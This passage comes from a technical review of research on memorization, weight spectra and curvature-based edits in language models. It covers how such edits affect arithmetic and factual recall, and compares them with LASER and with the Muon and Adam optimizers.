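The follow-up also includes the most direct test, removing the traps. Prakash and Martin mapped each trap back to the original weights and replaced it with a random vector. Replacing one in the first layer of the digit network weakened the preference for 5. But for most traps, replacement either lowered test accuracy further or made very little difference. Some replacements also lowered training accuracy. When training continued, the removed traps usually came back.

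If a trap were a separate memory that interfered with a general rule, removing it should let the rule work again. Merullo and colleagues saw this kind of recovery when they edited their vision transformer, which then gave mislabeled pictures their true labels. But for most traps, removal doesn't restore the rule. The network seems to depend on them by the time they form, or the damage is elsewhere.

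The follow-up sorts traps into "benign" and "harmful", but it counts a trap as harmful if replacing it either raises or lowers test accuracy. A trap that the network needs would therefore be labeled harmful. Prakash and Martin estimate which group a trap belongs to without test data by running random inputs through the network with and without the trap and comparing the outputs. The size of the difference tracked the change in test error within each network. This difference measures how much the network uses the trap, so it is only weak evidence of whether the trap stores anything memorized.

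### OpenAI's open-weight models

Prakash and Martin also ran WeightWatcher on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has published. Both had what they call an unusual number of layers with α below 2. The follow-up reports many traps in both and suggests that the models may have overfit in harmful ways.

Neither paper tests whether the flagged layers affect what the models do. By the same cutoff, half of the modular-addition network counted as overfit even when it performed best. Prakash and Martin fairly describe the trap counts as "screening evidence only". A useful next step would be to compare the counts with how much training text each model can recite, although a full test would need training data that OpenAI hasn't published.

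The follow-up includes a controlled experiment in which an eight-layer GPT-2-style network learned invented facts about 2,000 entities and had to combine pairs of facts to answer new questions. After very long training, its accuracy on unseen combinations fell, and traps appeared at about the point where its test loss was lowest. Traps can therefore appear in networks that aren't tiny, though this one was trained only on synthetic facts.

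### Other tests of α

One researcher who co-wrote these papers develops the tool they test, so independent results are especially useful. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, studied a two-layer network that learned a simple function of random inputs. They used the whole training set at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches, and estimated α in two ways.

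With a large learning rate, the first layer's spectrum became heavy-tailed after ten steps, well before the training loss was low. A heavy tail can therefore form before a network has memorized much. At moderate learning rates, α was roughly between 2 and 2.5, and lower α went with better predictions. At extremely high learning rates, α fell below 1.8 and predictions did not improve. This partly supports Martin and Mahoney's view that a tail can be too heavy.

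But as the learning rate rose from 1 to 100, one of the two estimates of α stayed about the same while the other kept falling. Kothapalli and colleagues think that a single outlying eigenvalue was distorting the first estimate. A precise cutoff at α = 2 is hard to defend if the value of α depends on how it is estimated.

In this experiment, α barely changed with either label noise or overfitting. Adding more noise to the training labels increased the network's errors, but its spectrum looked the same. A network that overfit 2,000 examples had an α of 1.8, compared with about 1.9 for one that trained on 8,000 and predicted much better.

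*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) found useful structure in the heavy tail. In one experiment, the correct answer depended on five directions in the input, and the trained weight matrix had five leading outliers. Networks with heavy-tailed spectra also generalized better than those whose spectra stayed random or gained a single outlier. A spectrum measured at one point in training may also leave out much of the network's history. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) notes that two training runs can end with similar exponents even if one became heavy-tailed at step 5 and the other at step 190.

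### Why the two views seem to conflict

Staats and colleagues found wrong labels among the intermediate singular values. Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by deleting low-curvature directions or, in their SVD edit, mostly small singular values. Prakash and Martin associate overfitting with traps, which are unusually large eigenvalues that appear when the weights are shuffled. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different matrices, because the other researchers analyzed the unshuffled weights. A network could store wrong labels in intermediate directions and also have a few huge weights, which can produce traps.

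At 100,000 steps, the digit network had fitted all 1,000 training pictures, but it had no traps and its average α was 4.0. Modular addition showed the same pattern. These early results agree with those of Staats and colleagues, since the networks had memorized their examples without any sign that these methods would flag. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that traps don't simply detect memorization.

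Training length probably explains some of the rest. Over two million passes through the same pictures, without weight decay, a few weights had time to grow very large. Staats and colleagues trained their networks for at most 500 passes. Language models are trained on most of their text far fewer times, so their memorized passages are more likely to resemble the early stage. Network size seems less important, since the GPT-2-style model also developed traps. But no experiment has varied size, training length and weight decay separately.

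Applying the K-FAC edit to the digit network at each stage would test this explanation. At 100,000 steps, deleting the low-curvature directions might raise test accuracy if the network had already begun to learn a general rule. After the collapse, the edit should help much less, because it would probably keep a direction that responds to overall brightness. Such a direction is active for almost every picture, so it probably has high curvature.

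## Why does arithmetic suffer when low-curvature directions are removed?

Deleting low-curvature directions does little harm to a model's predictions on average text, which contains few calculations. After Merullo and colleagues deleted these directions from layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, the model solved about a third fewer school mathematics problems, while its scores on logic puzzles hardly changed. The model may have memorized arithmetic facts, or it may calculate with a precise mechanism that would also have low average curvature because most text never uses it.

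### Which skills the edit damages

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited models on standard benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The last five rows of the table come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | K-FAC retention | BSN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% | 61.0% |
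| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 68% | 22.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 101% | 25.1% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% | 27.2% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% | 45.6% |
| Navigation | 70.8% | 62.4% | 88% | 66.4% |
| Word sorting | 13.6% | 13.6% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% | 75.6% |

The paper's main text reports 66–74% retention for mathematics, but multistep arithmetic, which appears only in the appendix, has 40% retention. The range also understates the loss on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. The mathematics score falls from 13.4 points above that level to 5.8, which is 43% retention.

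Multistep arithmetic may do worst simply because it chains more calculations together. Suppose each calculation the unedited model gets right has an 87% chance of staying right after the edit. The edited model would then still solve 66% of problems with three calculations and 38% of those with seven. These figures are close to the retention on GSM8K, where problems usually take a few steps, and on multistep arithmetic, where an expression has about seven operations. The fit is worse for SimpleMath, a set of two-digit additions and subtractions that Merullo and colleagues generated. Each problem takes one calculation, so retention should be 87%, but it is presumably the 74% at the top of their range. SimpleMath's numbers are larger than the single digits in the multistep task, which may explain the difference.

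General damage to the model doesn't explain the losses well. BSN, the supervised method for forgetting chosen text, raises perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit, but it keeps 90% of the GSM8K score and 93% of the multistep score. However, BSN also lowers the object counting score considerably, so that task may be fragile under many kinds of edit.

Merullo and colleagues contrast mathematics, where accuracy fell, with computer science, a seemingly related subject where it barely changed. The reported percentages are consistent with 410 computer science questions, of which the model answered 107 correctly before the edit and 108 after. With so few questions, the standard error of the change is about 3 percentage points, so the edit could have done some damage that the test missed. The mathematics result is much more precise because it comes from more than 1,300 questions. The difference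 between the two subjects is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Across other subjects, the drop in accuracy doesn't closely track how much calculation is needed. Physics fell by 3.7 points and business by 5.7, but health, where facts presumably matter more than calculation, fell by 4.4.

### The same reasoning with a wrong sum

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. The unedited model calculates 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, then adds 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model writes the same sentences and gets both multiplications right, but gets 220 for the final sum.

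Goodfire infers from this and similar examples that the lower mathematics scores come largely from arithmetic errors and that the model's reasoning is intact. The example fits that reading, but Merullo and colleagues say that some of the edited model's answers differ more from the original model's. They don't report how many of the new failures contain only a wrong calculation.

A direct test would be to have a program correct each calculation as the edited model writes it. If the score returned to about 67.5%, the model's reasoning would have survived the edit. A smaller recovery would mean that the edit had also damaged the model's ability to set up the problem.

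### Does logic improve?

The model's largest gain in BIG-Bench Hard was on Boolean expressions, such as "True and not False". If the task has 250 questions, as the percentages suggest, the model got 191 right before the edit and 203 after, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the gain is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. It is also the largest gain among 27 tasks, and we would expect a few sizable gains among that many even if the edit had no effect on logic.

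Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, which counts only the questions where the result changed, could be more sensitive. If the edit fixed 21 answers and broke 9, the net gain of 12 would just pass the usual 5% significance test. If it fixed 36 and broke 24, the net gain would be the same but could easily be due to chance. Merullo and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

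Pooling similar tasks shows the edit's effect on logic more clearly. Nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks are mostly about logic: Boolean expressions, three sizes of ordering puzzle, three sizes of a puzzle about people swapping objects, a task about who is telling the truth, and one about invalid arguments. Their average rises from 45.9% to 46.8% after the edit, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. A fall of more than about two points is therefore unlikely, which supports the claim that the edit spares logic, but there is little evidence that it improves logic. Multistep arithmetic, by comparison, falls by about five standard errors.

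The paper's example of improved logic is also weaker than it looks, because the edited model makes two mistakes before reaching the right answer. The expression "False or not (True) and False" evaluates to False. The unedited model answers True. The edited model answers False, but it groups the expression as "(False or not True) and False", which breaks the order of operations given earlier in its output. It then evaluates the bracketed part as True instead of False. Neither mistake affects the answer, because anything combined with False by "and" is False. Errors like these can leave the answer unchanged in a logic puzzle with only two possible answers, but a wrong number in a sum almost always makes the total wrong.

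### A table of sums

Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model with 7 billion weights might have memorized arithmetic problems. Goodfire compares this to the multiplication tables that people learn by heart. The idea is plausible for small numbers, since there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Each stored sum would matter only when that sum came up, so its weight directions would have very low average curvature.

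But studies of other language models have found little sign of such a table. The parts of these models that matter for arithmetic respond to broad patterns in the numbers rather than to individual sums. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of OLMo 2, so it might still use such a table.

Someone could test whether the model stores sums in a table by counting how often each sum occurs in OLMo 2's public training data and checking whether the edited model fails more often on the rare ones. The comparison would have to use numbers of similar size, because sums of small numbers are both more common and easier. If the model does use a table, it might keep 50 + 50 and lose 47 + 56, and a failure on 47 + 56 would be little evidence that it also fails on 47 + 57.

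### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models neither memorize sums nor follow a general method. The researchers searched four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, for the neurons that most affect the answers to arithmetic problems, where a neuron is one entry of the longer vector inside an MLP block. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behavior.

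Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes every answer in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, it raises the probability of the right answer, 158, but does the same for 157 and 159. Suppose a second neuron does this for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers between 140 and 160. Only 158 is made more likely by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

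One test of whether the rules matter was to set all the neurons for one type of rule to zero. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. A second test switched off neurons matched to several rules that applied to a given problem. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of important neurons whose rules didn't apply.

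A rule that applies only to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 would go unused on nearly all text, so the K-FAC edit might well delete it. The edited layers, 23 to 25 of 32, are also within the range that contributes to arithmetic answers in Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers and where the MLP blocks contribute from layer 16 onward.

Losing one rule would reduce support for the right answer without eliminating it. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the unedited model got wrong had enough relevant neurons, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

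If the edit deletes rules like these, the edited model's errors should cluster. For example, it might fail on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 but still solve those with results between 200 and 230, regardless of how often each problem appears in the training data. The edit should also affect addition and subtraction differently, since roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. A stricter test would be to find the rules in OLMo 2 first, measure how much the edit weakens each one, and predict which problems the edited model will get wrong.

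### Numbers on circles

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, models do follow a general method, though an unfamiliar one. They found that three language models represent a number $a$ roughly as

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]^\top,$$

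where $C$ is a fixed matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each step of one is 36 degrees, so 7 and 17 point the same way.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. To add 17 and 25 on this circle, the model would add 252 and 180 degrees. The result, 432 degrees, is a full turn plus 72 degrees, which stands for a last digit of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 61.2 and 90 degrees, and their sum of 151.2 degrees stands for 42. Combining the circles narrows down the answer, because the large one gives its approximate size and the small ones give its last digit and whether it is even.

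Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing a model's internal representation of a number with the one their formula gives. This worked almost as well as restoring the original activations. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, and the formula fit the sum less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the two older models. They suspect that Llama's gated MLP blocks, which OLMo 2 also has, allow other methods of addition.

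Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, located part of the mechanism for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 that fall into groups, each working on a circle with a particular period. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP block lowered it only to 86%.

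The same neurons help to answer questions about hours, weekdays and months. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of its activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Since the mechanism works for both numbers and months, it can't be just a table of written sums.

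They could also steer the answer by changing the positions on the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

The narrow-rule and circle explanations partly overlap. A neuron that responds when a result ends in 8 could be one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules or part of the circle with period 10. The explanations differ on how the neurons combine. Feucht and colleagues show that the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector pointing at the right position on the circle, which takes more coordination than a collection of separate rules requires. However, their 28 neurons account for most of what the MLP block does in just one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain all the middle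 and late layers.

If OLMo 2 adds in this way, the K-FAC edit could break a general method without deleting any memorized sums, a possibility Merullo and colleagues mention. Many of the 28 neurons in Llama read one number through the gate projection and the other through the up projection, at least in questions about hours, weekdays and months. The edit changes both projections, and because the MLP block multiplies their outputs, damage to either one would spoil the result.

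The position of the edit complicates this explanation. Llama's addition neurons are in layer 18, and OLMo 2, which has as many layers, may also have computed the sum before layer 23. If so, the edit would damage the step that turns the sum into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace errors in an unedited model, GPT-J, to this last step, where the model also gives strong support to numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, and these errors were no more likely when the model had to carry a digit. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar failure with months. When Llama named the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum.

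In OLMo 2, a probe could test whether the activations entering layer 23 encode the correct sum. The edit can't change these activations as long as the preceding text is the same. If they encode the sum and the edited model still answers wrongly, the edit has damaged the conversion of the sum into an answer.

The errors could also indicate which circle was lost. Losing the circle with period 2 should produce answers that are off by one. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons for that circle, the model's probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbors. Losing the circle with period 100 should leave the last digit correct and make the rest unreliable. The answer of 220 sheep fits that pattern, but all the numbers in the problem end in zero, so the last digit was easy to get right.

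If removing these directions damages an addition mechanism that arithmetic shares with calendar questions, the model should do worse on calendar questions too. The score on BIG-Bench Hard's date understanding task falls only from 62.8% to 59.6%, less than one standard error. This is weak evidence against damage to a shared mechanism, although some of the task's questions need little or no addition, and OLMo 2 may not have such a mechanism.

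### No tolerance for small errors

Arithmetic might suffer first even if the edit damages every skill equally. A model can choose a slightly worse word and still write a good sentence, but an answer of 259 is wrong when the correct answer is 260.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show how little inaccuracy addition can tolerate. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, with an almost perfect fit ($R^2$ of 0.997). They then added pairs of numbers along the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that models represent numbers on circles to protect against such errors. Neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so an error of 2 degrees can change the answer, but they are 180 degrees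 apart on the circle with period 2.

Two results count against this explanation. BSN damages the model more than the K-FAC edit does, as measured by perplexity, but leaves most of the arithmetic intact. Word sorting, in which the model puts a list of words in alphabetical order, also requires an exact answer, yet the K-FAC edit leaves its score unchanged at 13.6%.

Neither result is decisive. The model sorted only about 34 of 250 lists correctly to begin with, so the word-sorting score might not show a moderate loss. BSN makes a very different kind of change. Its settings suggest that it masked only about 0.15% of the weights it could choose from. Its damage also seems mostly limited to a few inputs, which may not include sums.

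A fairer comparison would delete randomly chosen pairs of eigenvectors from the same six matrices until perplexity rises to 22.84, as it does after the K-FAC edit, and then run the benchmarks. A second version could match the total squared change in the weights instead. If arithmetic scores fall by a third in both versions while logic scores hold steady, low curvature has little to do with the drop. If arithmetic scores hold up, the low-curvature directions must contain something that arithmetic specifically needs. The SVD edit would be a quicker first check, because it already exists and has a similar perplexity, but Merullo and colleagues list benchmark scores only for BSN and K-FAC.

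Scoring the tests by the probability the model assigns to the right answer would also help. Accuracy counts a problem as wrong whether the right answer has become the second most likely or almost impossible, while the probability distinguishes these cases. If that probability falls about as much on logic puzzles as on arithmetic, arithmetic looks worse only because exact scoring is stricter.

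## Why does recall of facts suffer, and of rare facts most?

The edit that damages arithmetic in OLMo 2 7B also impairs its recall of facts. The loss is easier to identify here than in arithmetic, because Merullo and colleagues tested the model on trivia questions both with and without a text containing the answer. The edited model can usually still find the answer in the text but often can't recall it without the text, and it seems to lose rare facts first.

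An earlier experiment appears to contradict this. Researchers deleted up to 99% of the singular components of a single MLP matrix, and the models got better at factual questions, especially about rare facts. Both results can be right, because some components store a fact while others interfere with recalling it, and selecting components by size can remove different ones than selecting them by curvature.

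### Recalling an answer and reading it

In a closed-book test, the model has to answer from its weights, while an open-book test includes a text with the relevant information in the prompt.

| Test | Type | Unedited | K-FAC | BSN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA | Closed-book | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Relations | Closed-book | 74.9% | 64.4% | unclear |
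| OpenBookQA | Closed-book | 80.4% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| TriviaQA with source text | Open-book | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| OpenBookQA with a supporting fact | Open-book | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| BoolQ | Open-book | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |

PopQA consists of short questions about people, places and works. Relations covers 26 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice test of elementary science, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, each about a passage.

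The two versions of TriviaQA require nearly the same skills, since in both the model has to understand the question and write a short answer in the expected form. With the source text, the edited model keeps 95% of its original score. If damage to these shared skills lowered the closed-book score by the same proportion, it would fall from 78.0% to about 74%. It actually falls to 64.8%, so roughly nine of the 13 lost points seem to be due to lost recall.

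This estimate is rough, because finding an answer in a text isn't quite the same as writing one from memory. A model can copy words from its prompt using its attention layers, which the edit doesn't change. The unedited model also scores two points lower when given the source text, perhaps because the prompt is much longer.

BSN has the opposite effect on TriviaQA, lowering the closed-book score by only 1.4 points and the open-book score by 5.2. Closed-book questions are therefore not simply more fragile. However, BSN may still harm other kinds of recall. Its published score on Relations is 0.268, which would mean a very large drop whether the figure is a percentage or a fraction.

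The K-FAC edit doesn't damage all recall equally. On OpenBookQA without the supporting fact, the model has to rely on what it knows about elementary science, and the edit hardly changes its score. These facts are probably common in the training data. The multiple-choice format may help too, since the model only has to recognize the right answer.

The unedited model's activations fit this pattern. In the layers that the edit changes, memorized text activates the low-curvature half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions do when the fact is supplied. TriviaQA questions activate these directions relatively more strongly than ordinary text does.

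### Which facts disappear first

Merullo and colleagues also break down the Relations results by type of fact. Accuracy in naming a company's CEO falls by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on other relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changes by only a few points. They conclude that facts of more frequent types survive better.

But they ordered the relations by how well an earlier model, OLMo 1, encodes them linearly, not by counting how often the facts occur. A relation is encoded linearly if a single linear map can turn the model's representation of a subject (such as France) into that of the answer (Paris). Previous research linked linear encoding to how often subject and answer occur together, but the match is imperfect, and OLMo 1 was trained on different data. A relation might also survive *because* the model encodes it linearly, regardless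 of how common it is.

Companies also change CEOs, so the training data may contain several answers for the same company, which could make these facts fragile even if they were common. A better test would count how often each subject and answer occur together in OLMo 2's public training data, then compare common and rare facts within the same relation.

### Why a rare fact should be flat

There is still good reason to expect a fact's frequency to matter, because curvature averaged over the training data gives little weight to anything rare. A linear associative memory, a single matrix $W$ that stores each fact as an outer product, makes this precise. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a memory to study how models learn rare facts.

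Let $s_k$ be the vector for a question, such as "the capital of France", and $o_k$ the vector for its answer. If all the question vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and so do all the answer vectors, the memory can be written as

$$W = \sum_k c_k\, o_k s_k^\top,$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of fact $k$. The model scores each possible answer by its dot product with $Ws_k$ and turns the scores into probabilities. If question $k$ makes up a fraction $p_k$ of the data and the model gives its answer probability $f_k$, the average curvature along $o_ks_k^\top$ is

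$$p_k\, f_k\,(1-f_k).$$

Suppose there are 100 facts. Twenty common facts account for 80% of the questions, or 4% each, and the 80 rare ones account for 0.25% each. If the model gives every right answer a probability of 0.9, the curvature is 0.0036 for a common fact and 0.000225 for a rare one, a ratio of 16. K-FAC exaggerates this ratio to about 60 because it averages activations and gradients separately.

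The K-FAC edit with the 60% threshold would keep all the common facts and delete all the rare ones. The input patterns of the common facts hold 80% of the curvature mass, and every pair that contains one of them ranks above every pair that contains a rare pattern, so the edit reaches its threshold before it gets to any rare fact. The model would still give the common answers a probability of 0.9, but it would guess among 100 answers on rare questions.

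This order can reverse when the model is very certain of the common facts. If it gives their answers a probability of 0.999 instead, the curvature for a common fact drops to 0.00004, well below that of a rare one. K-FAC would still score the common facts about nine times as high as the rare ones. The edit would then spare common facts only because of K-FAC's approximation, and an edit that used the exact curvature would spare the rare ones.

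The example gives each fact its own direction, which real models can't do. According to *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026), a $d \times d$ matrix can store on the order of $d^2$ facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, although it has only $d$ singular components. Many facts then have to share each component. Deleting one component would slightly weaken many facts instead of erasing one, and the facts that were barely strong enough to be recalled would be lost first.

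### An edit that improves recall

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that deleting parts of a model can improve its recall. Their method, LASER (Layer-Selective Rank Reduction), keeps only the largest singular components of a chosen weight matrix. For each model and task, they tried deleting different amounts from the MLP matrices in every layer. They picked the best edit using 20% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

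| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with LASER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| WikidataQA | 51.8% | 65.9% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| HotPotQA | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |

CounterFact and WikidataQA test single facts, such as a person's native language or a country's neighbor. HotPotQA has harder questions with longer answers. The largest gains were in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. For both single-fact tests, the best edit kept only 1% of the components in the input matrix of GPT-J's last MLP block, or about 40 of 4,096. (A table caption gives the remaining rank as 4, which must be a mistake.)

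To see which facts benefited, Sharma and colleagues searched GPT-J's public training data for texts that mention both the subject and the answer. Recall improved most for facts that occurred rarely. They measured frequency more directly than Merullo and colleagues did, and found the opposite pattern. Part of the reason may be that the model presumably already knew most of the common facts, which left less room for improvement.

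In the associative memory, rare facts are unlikely to have larger components than common ones, and early in training their components are much smaller. If GPT-J stored its rare facts in the small components of its last MLP matrix, LASER would have destroyed them. The rare facts must therefore be in the components LASER kept or elsewhere in the model, and the components it deleted must have been interfering with them.

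Two further results support this. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without using singular components, produced a similar improvement. Removing the layer completely could also work better than leaving its matrix intact, though not as well as LASER.

Sharma and colleagues also ran GPT-J with only the small components of the matrix. On questions where LASER had corrected the answer, the model now gave either a wrong answer of the right type or a very common word such as "the" or "of". They suggest that the large and small components lead to different answers, and that the model outputs a common word when the two conflict.

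### Common words that hide the answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trace the common words to simple associations between neighboring words. After "in", the next word is often "the", whatever the sentence is about. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After they applied LASER, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300.

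The unedited model had already stored the answer, since it continued the prompt with "the north of Spain". A test that checks only the next token would mark this wrong. Chen and colleagues note that ending the prompt with "in the country of" also makes the unedited model output "Spain". LASER had made the fact easier to elicit but hadn't added it to the model.

The researchers reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer trained to copy a word from earlier in the text. In half the training examples, a fixed meaningless token replaced the right word, and the trained model predicted this token about half the time. When they removed the second MLP block, the model gave the right word a probability of about 0.98. That block had learned to predict the meaningless token, while the attention layers had learned to find the right word.

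The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why removing such associations would help recall of rare facts most. A model can often get a lower loss on a rare fact by predicting a likely generic phrase than by predicting the true name. Common words would then hide the answers to rare facts more often than the answers to common facts.

The length of the answers helps to test this explanation. On CounterFact, GPT-J could write only one token, so starting with "the" always counted as a failure, and LASER added 10.9 points. Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens, enough for "the north of Spain", and gained only 2.0. But GPT-J gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA, where it could also write ten tokens. In the analysis by frequency, a fact counted as recalled if its answer was among the ten most likely tokens, so one or two common words ranked above it wouldn't have mattered.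 Common first words therefore explain only part of the improvement, and LASER must also have removed other wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on the prompt. On GSM8K math problems, LASER raised the Phi-3 model's score from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example, but lowered it from 82.7% to 82.3% when the prompt contained eight. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. If worked examples already steer a model away from generic continuations, LASER has less to correct, and the damage it does becomes visible in the scores.

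### How the two edits can have opposite effects

Chen and colleagues also prove that a matrix can store a common word in its smallest singular component. A small example shows how this happens and why ranking by curvature can lead to the opposite choice.

Take a memory with two equally frequent questions. In 70% of the training examples the next word is the right answer, and in the other 30% it is "the". The columns of the following matrix contain the scores for the two questions, and the rows stand for the first answer, the second answer and "the":

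$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.85 & -6.85\\ -6.85 & 3.85\\ 3 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.35 & -5.35\\ -5.35 & 5.35\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & -1.5\\ -1.5 & -1.5\\ 3 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

These scores give the right answer a probability of 0.7 and "the" a probability of 0.3, as in the data. The two matrices on the right are the singular components. The first separates the two answers, and the second favors "the" for both questions.

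| Component | Singular value | Average curvature | What the model answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the answers apart | 10.7 | 0.05 | "the", with probability 0.98 |
| Favors "the" | 5.2 | 0.16 | The right answer, with probability 0.995 |

LASER would delete the component with the smaller singular value, and the model would answer correctly. The K-FAC edit with the 60% threshold would delete the flatter component, and the model would answer "the" to both questions. So an edit can make the same stored facts easier or impossible to recall, depending on how it ranks the components.

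It isn't known whether this happens in OLMo 2. If it does, the K-FAC-edited model should often replace specific answers with generic ones. One published sample fits this prediction. Given the start of a sentence about the borders of Bloomfield Township, the unedited model names two counties (not necessarily the right ones), while the edited model writes "the southern border of the township". But the edited model still completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A proper test would be to sort its wrong answers on PopQA into generic phrases and wrong names.

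The two experiments also edit layers at different depths, which could explain the results. The K-FAC edit changes layers that are followed by six more. LASER's largest gains came from editing GPT-J's last MLP block, where a fact recalled earlier in the model may only have to compete with other predictions. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, reducing the MLP matrices of earlier layers lowered recall, and reduction began to improve recall only around layer 20 of 28.

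The researchers also chose their edits for different purposes. Sharma and colleagues looked for the edit that most improved each test, so their results show that *some* deletion helps. Merullo and colleagues chose an edit that stops recitation, and it harmed recall of facts as a side effect. Searching OLMo 2 for the K-FAC edit that most improves PopQA would be a fairer comparison with LASER. Merullo and colleagues also used an SVD edit to suppress recitation but don't report its effect on recall of facts, so measuring that would also help.

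### Optimizers that learn rare facts

Research on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, offers indirect evidence that rare facts depend on flat directions. Language models are usually trained with Adam. A newer optimizer, Muon, computes the SVD of the accumulated gradient (in practice an approximation) and sets all its singular values to one, so every direction gets a step of the same size.

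The memory with 100 facts shows why this helps. If $W$ starts at zero, the gradient for each fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs. One large step of ordinary gradient descent that gives the common answers a probability of 0.9 leaves the rare answers at 0.015, barely better than guessing. A step of Muon gives nearly all the answers the same probability. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) likewise finds that Muon reduces the disadvantage of rare facts in a linear memory.

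Wang and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 160 million weights on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned the frequent biographies almost perfectly with either optimizer, Muon or Adam, but it learned the rare ones faster and more evenly with Muon.

In experiments on ordinary web text, Muon's advantage came mostly from the MLP blocks and from the attention matrices that carry content between positions. Using Muon for only these parts gave about 94% of the improvement in loss from using it throughout the model. Merullo and colleagues also made their edit in the MLP blocks.

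In a follow-up, *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the loss along each optimizer's steps in a model with 124 million weights. For steps of equal length, the curvature was on average 1.76 times as high along Adam's steps as along Muon's. The gap widened when they trained on artificial text with more unequal frequencies. Muon thus moves the weights more along flat directions than Adam does, especially when much of the data is rare. But they didn't measure recall of facts, so the results don't show that flat directions store facts.

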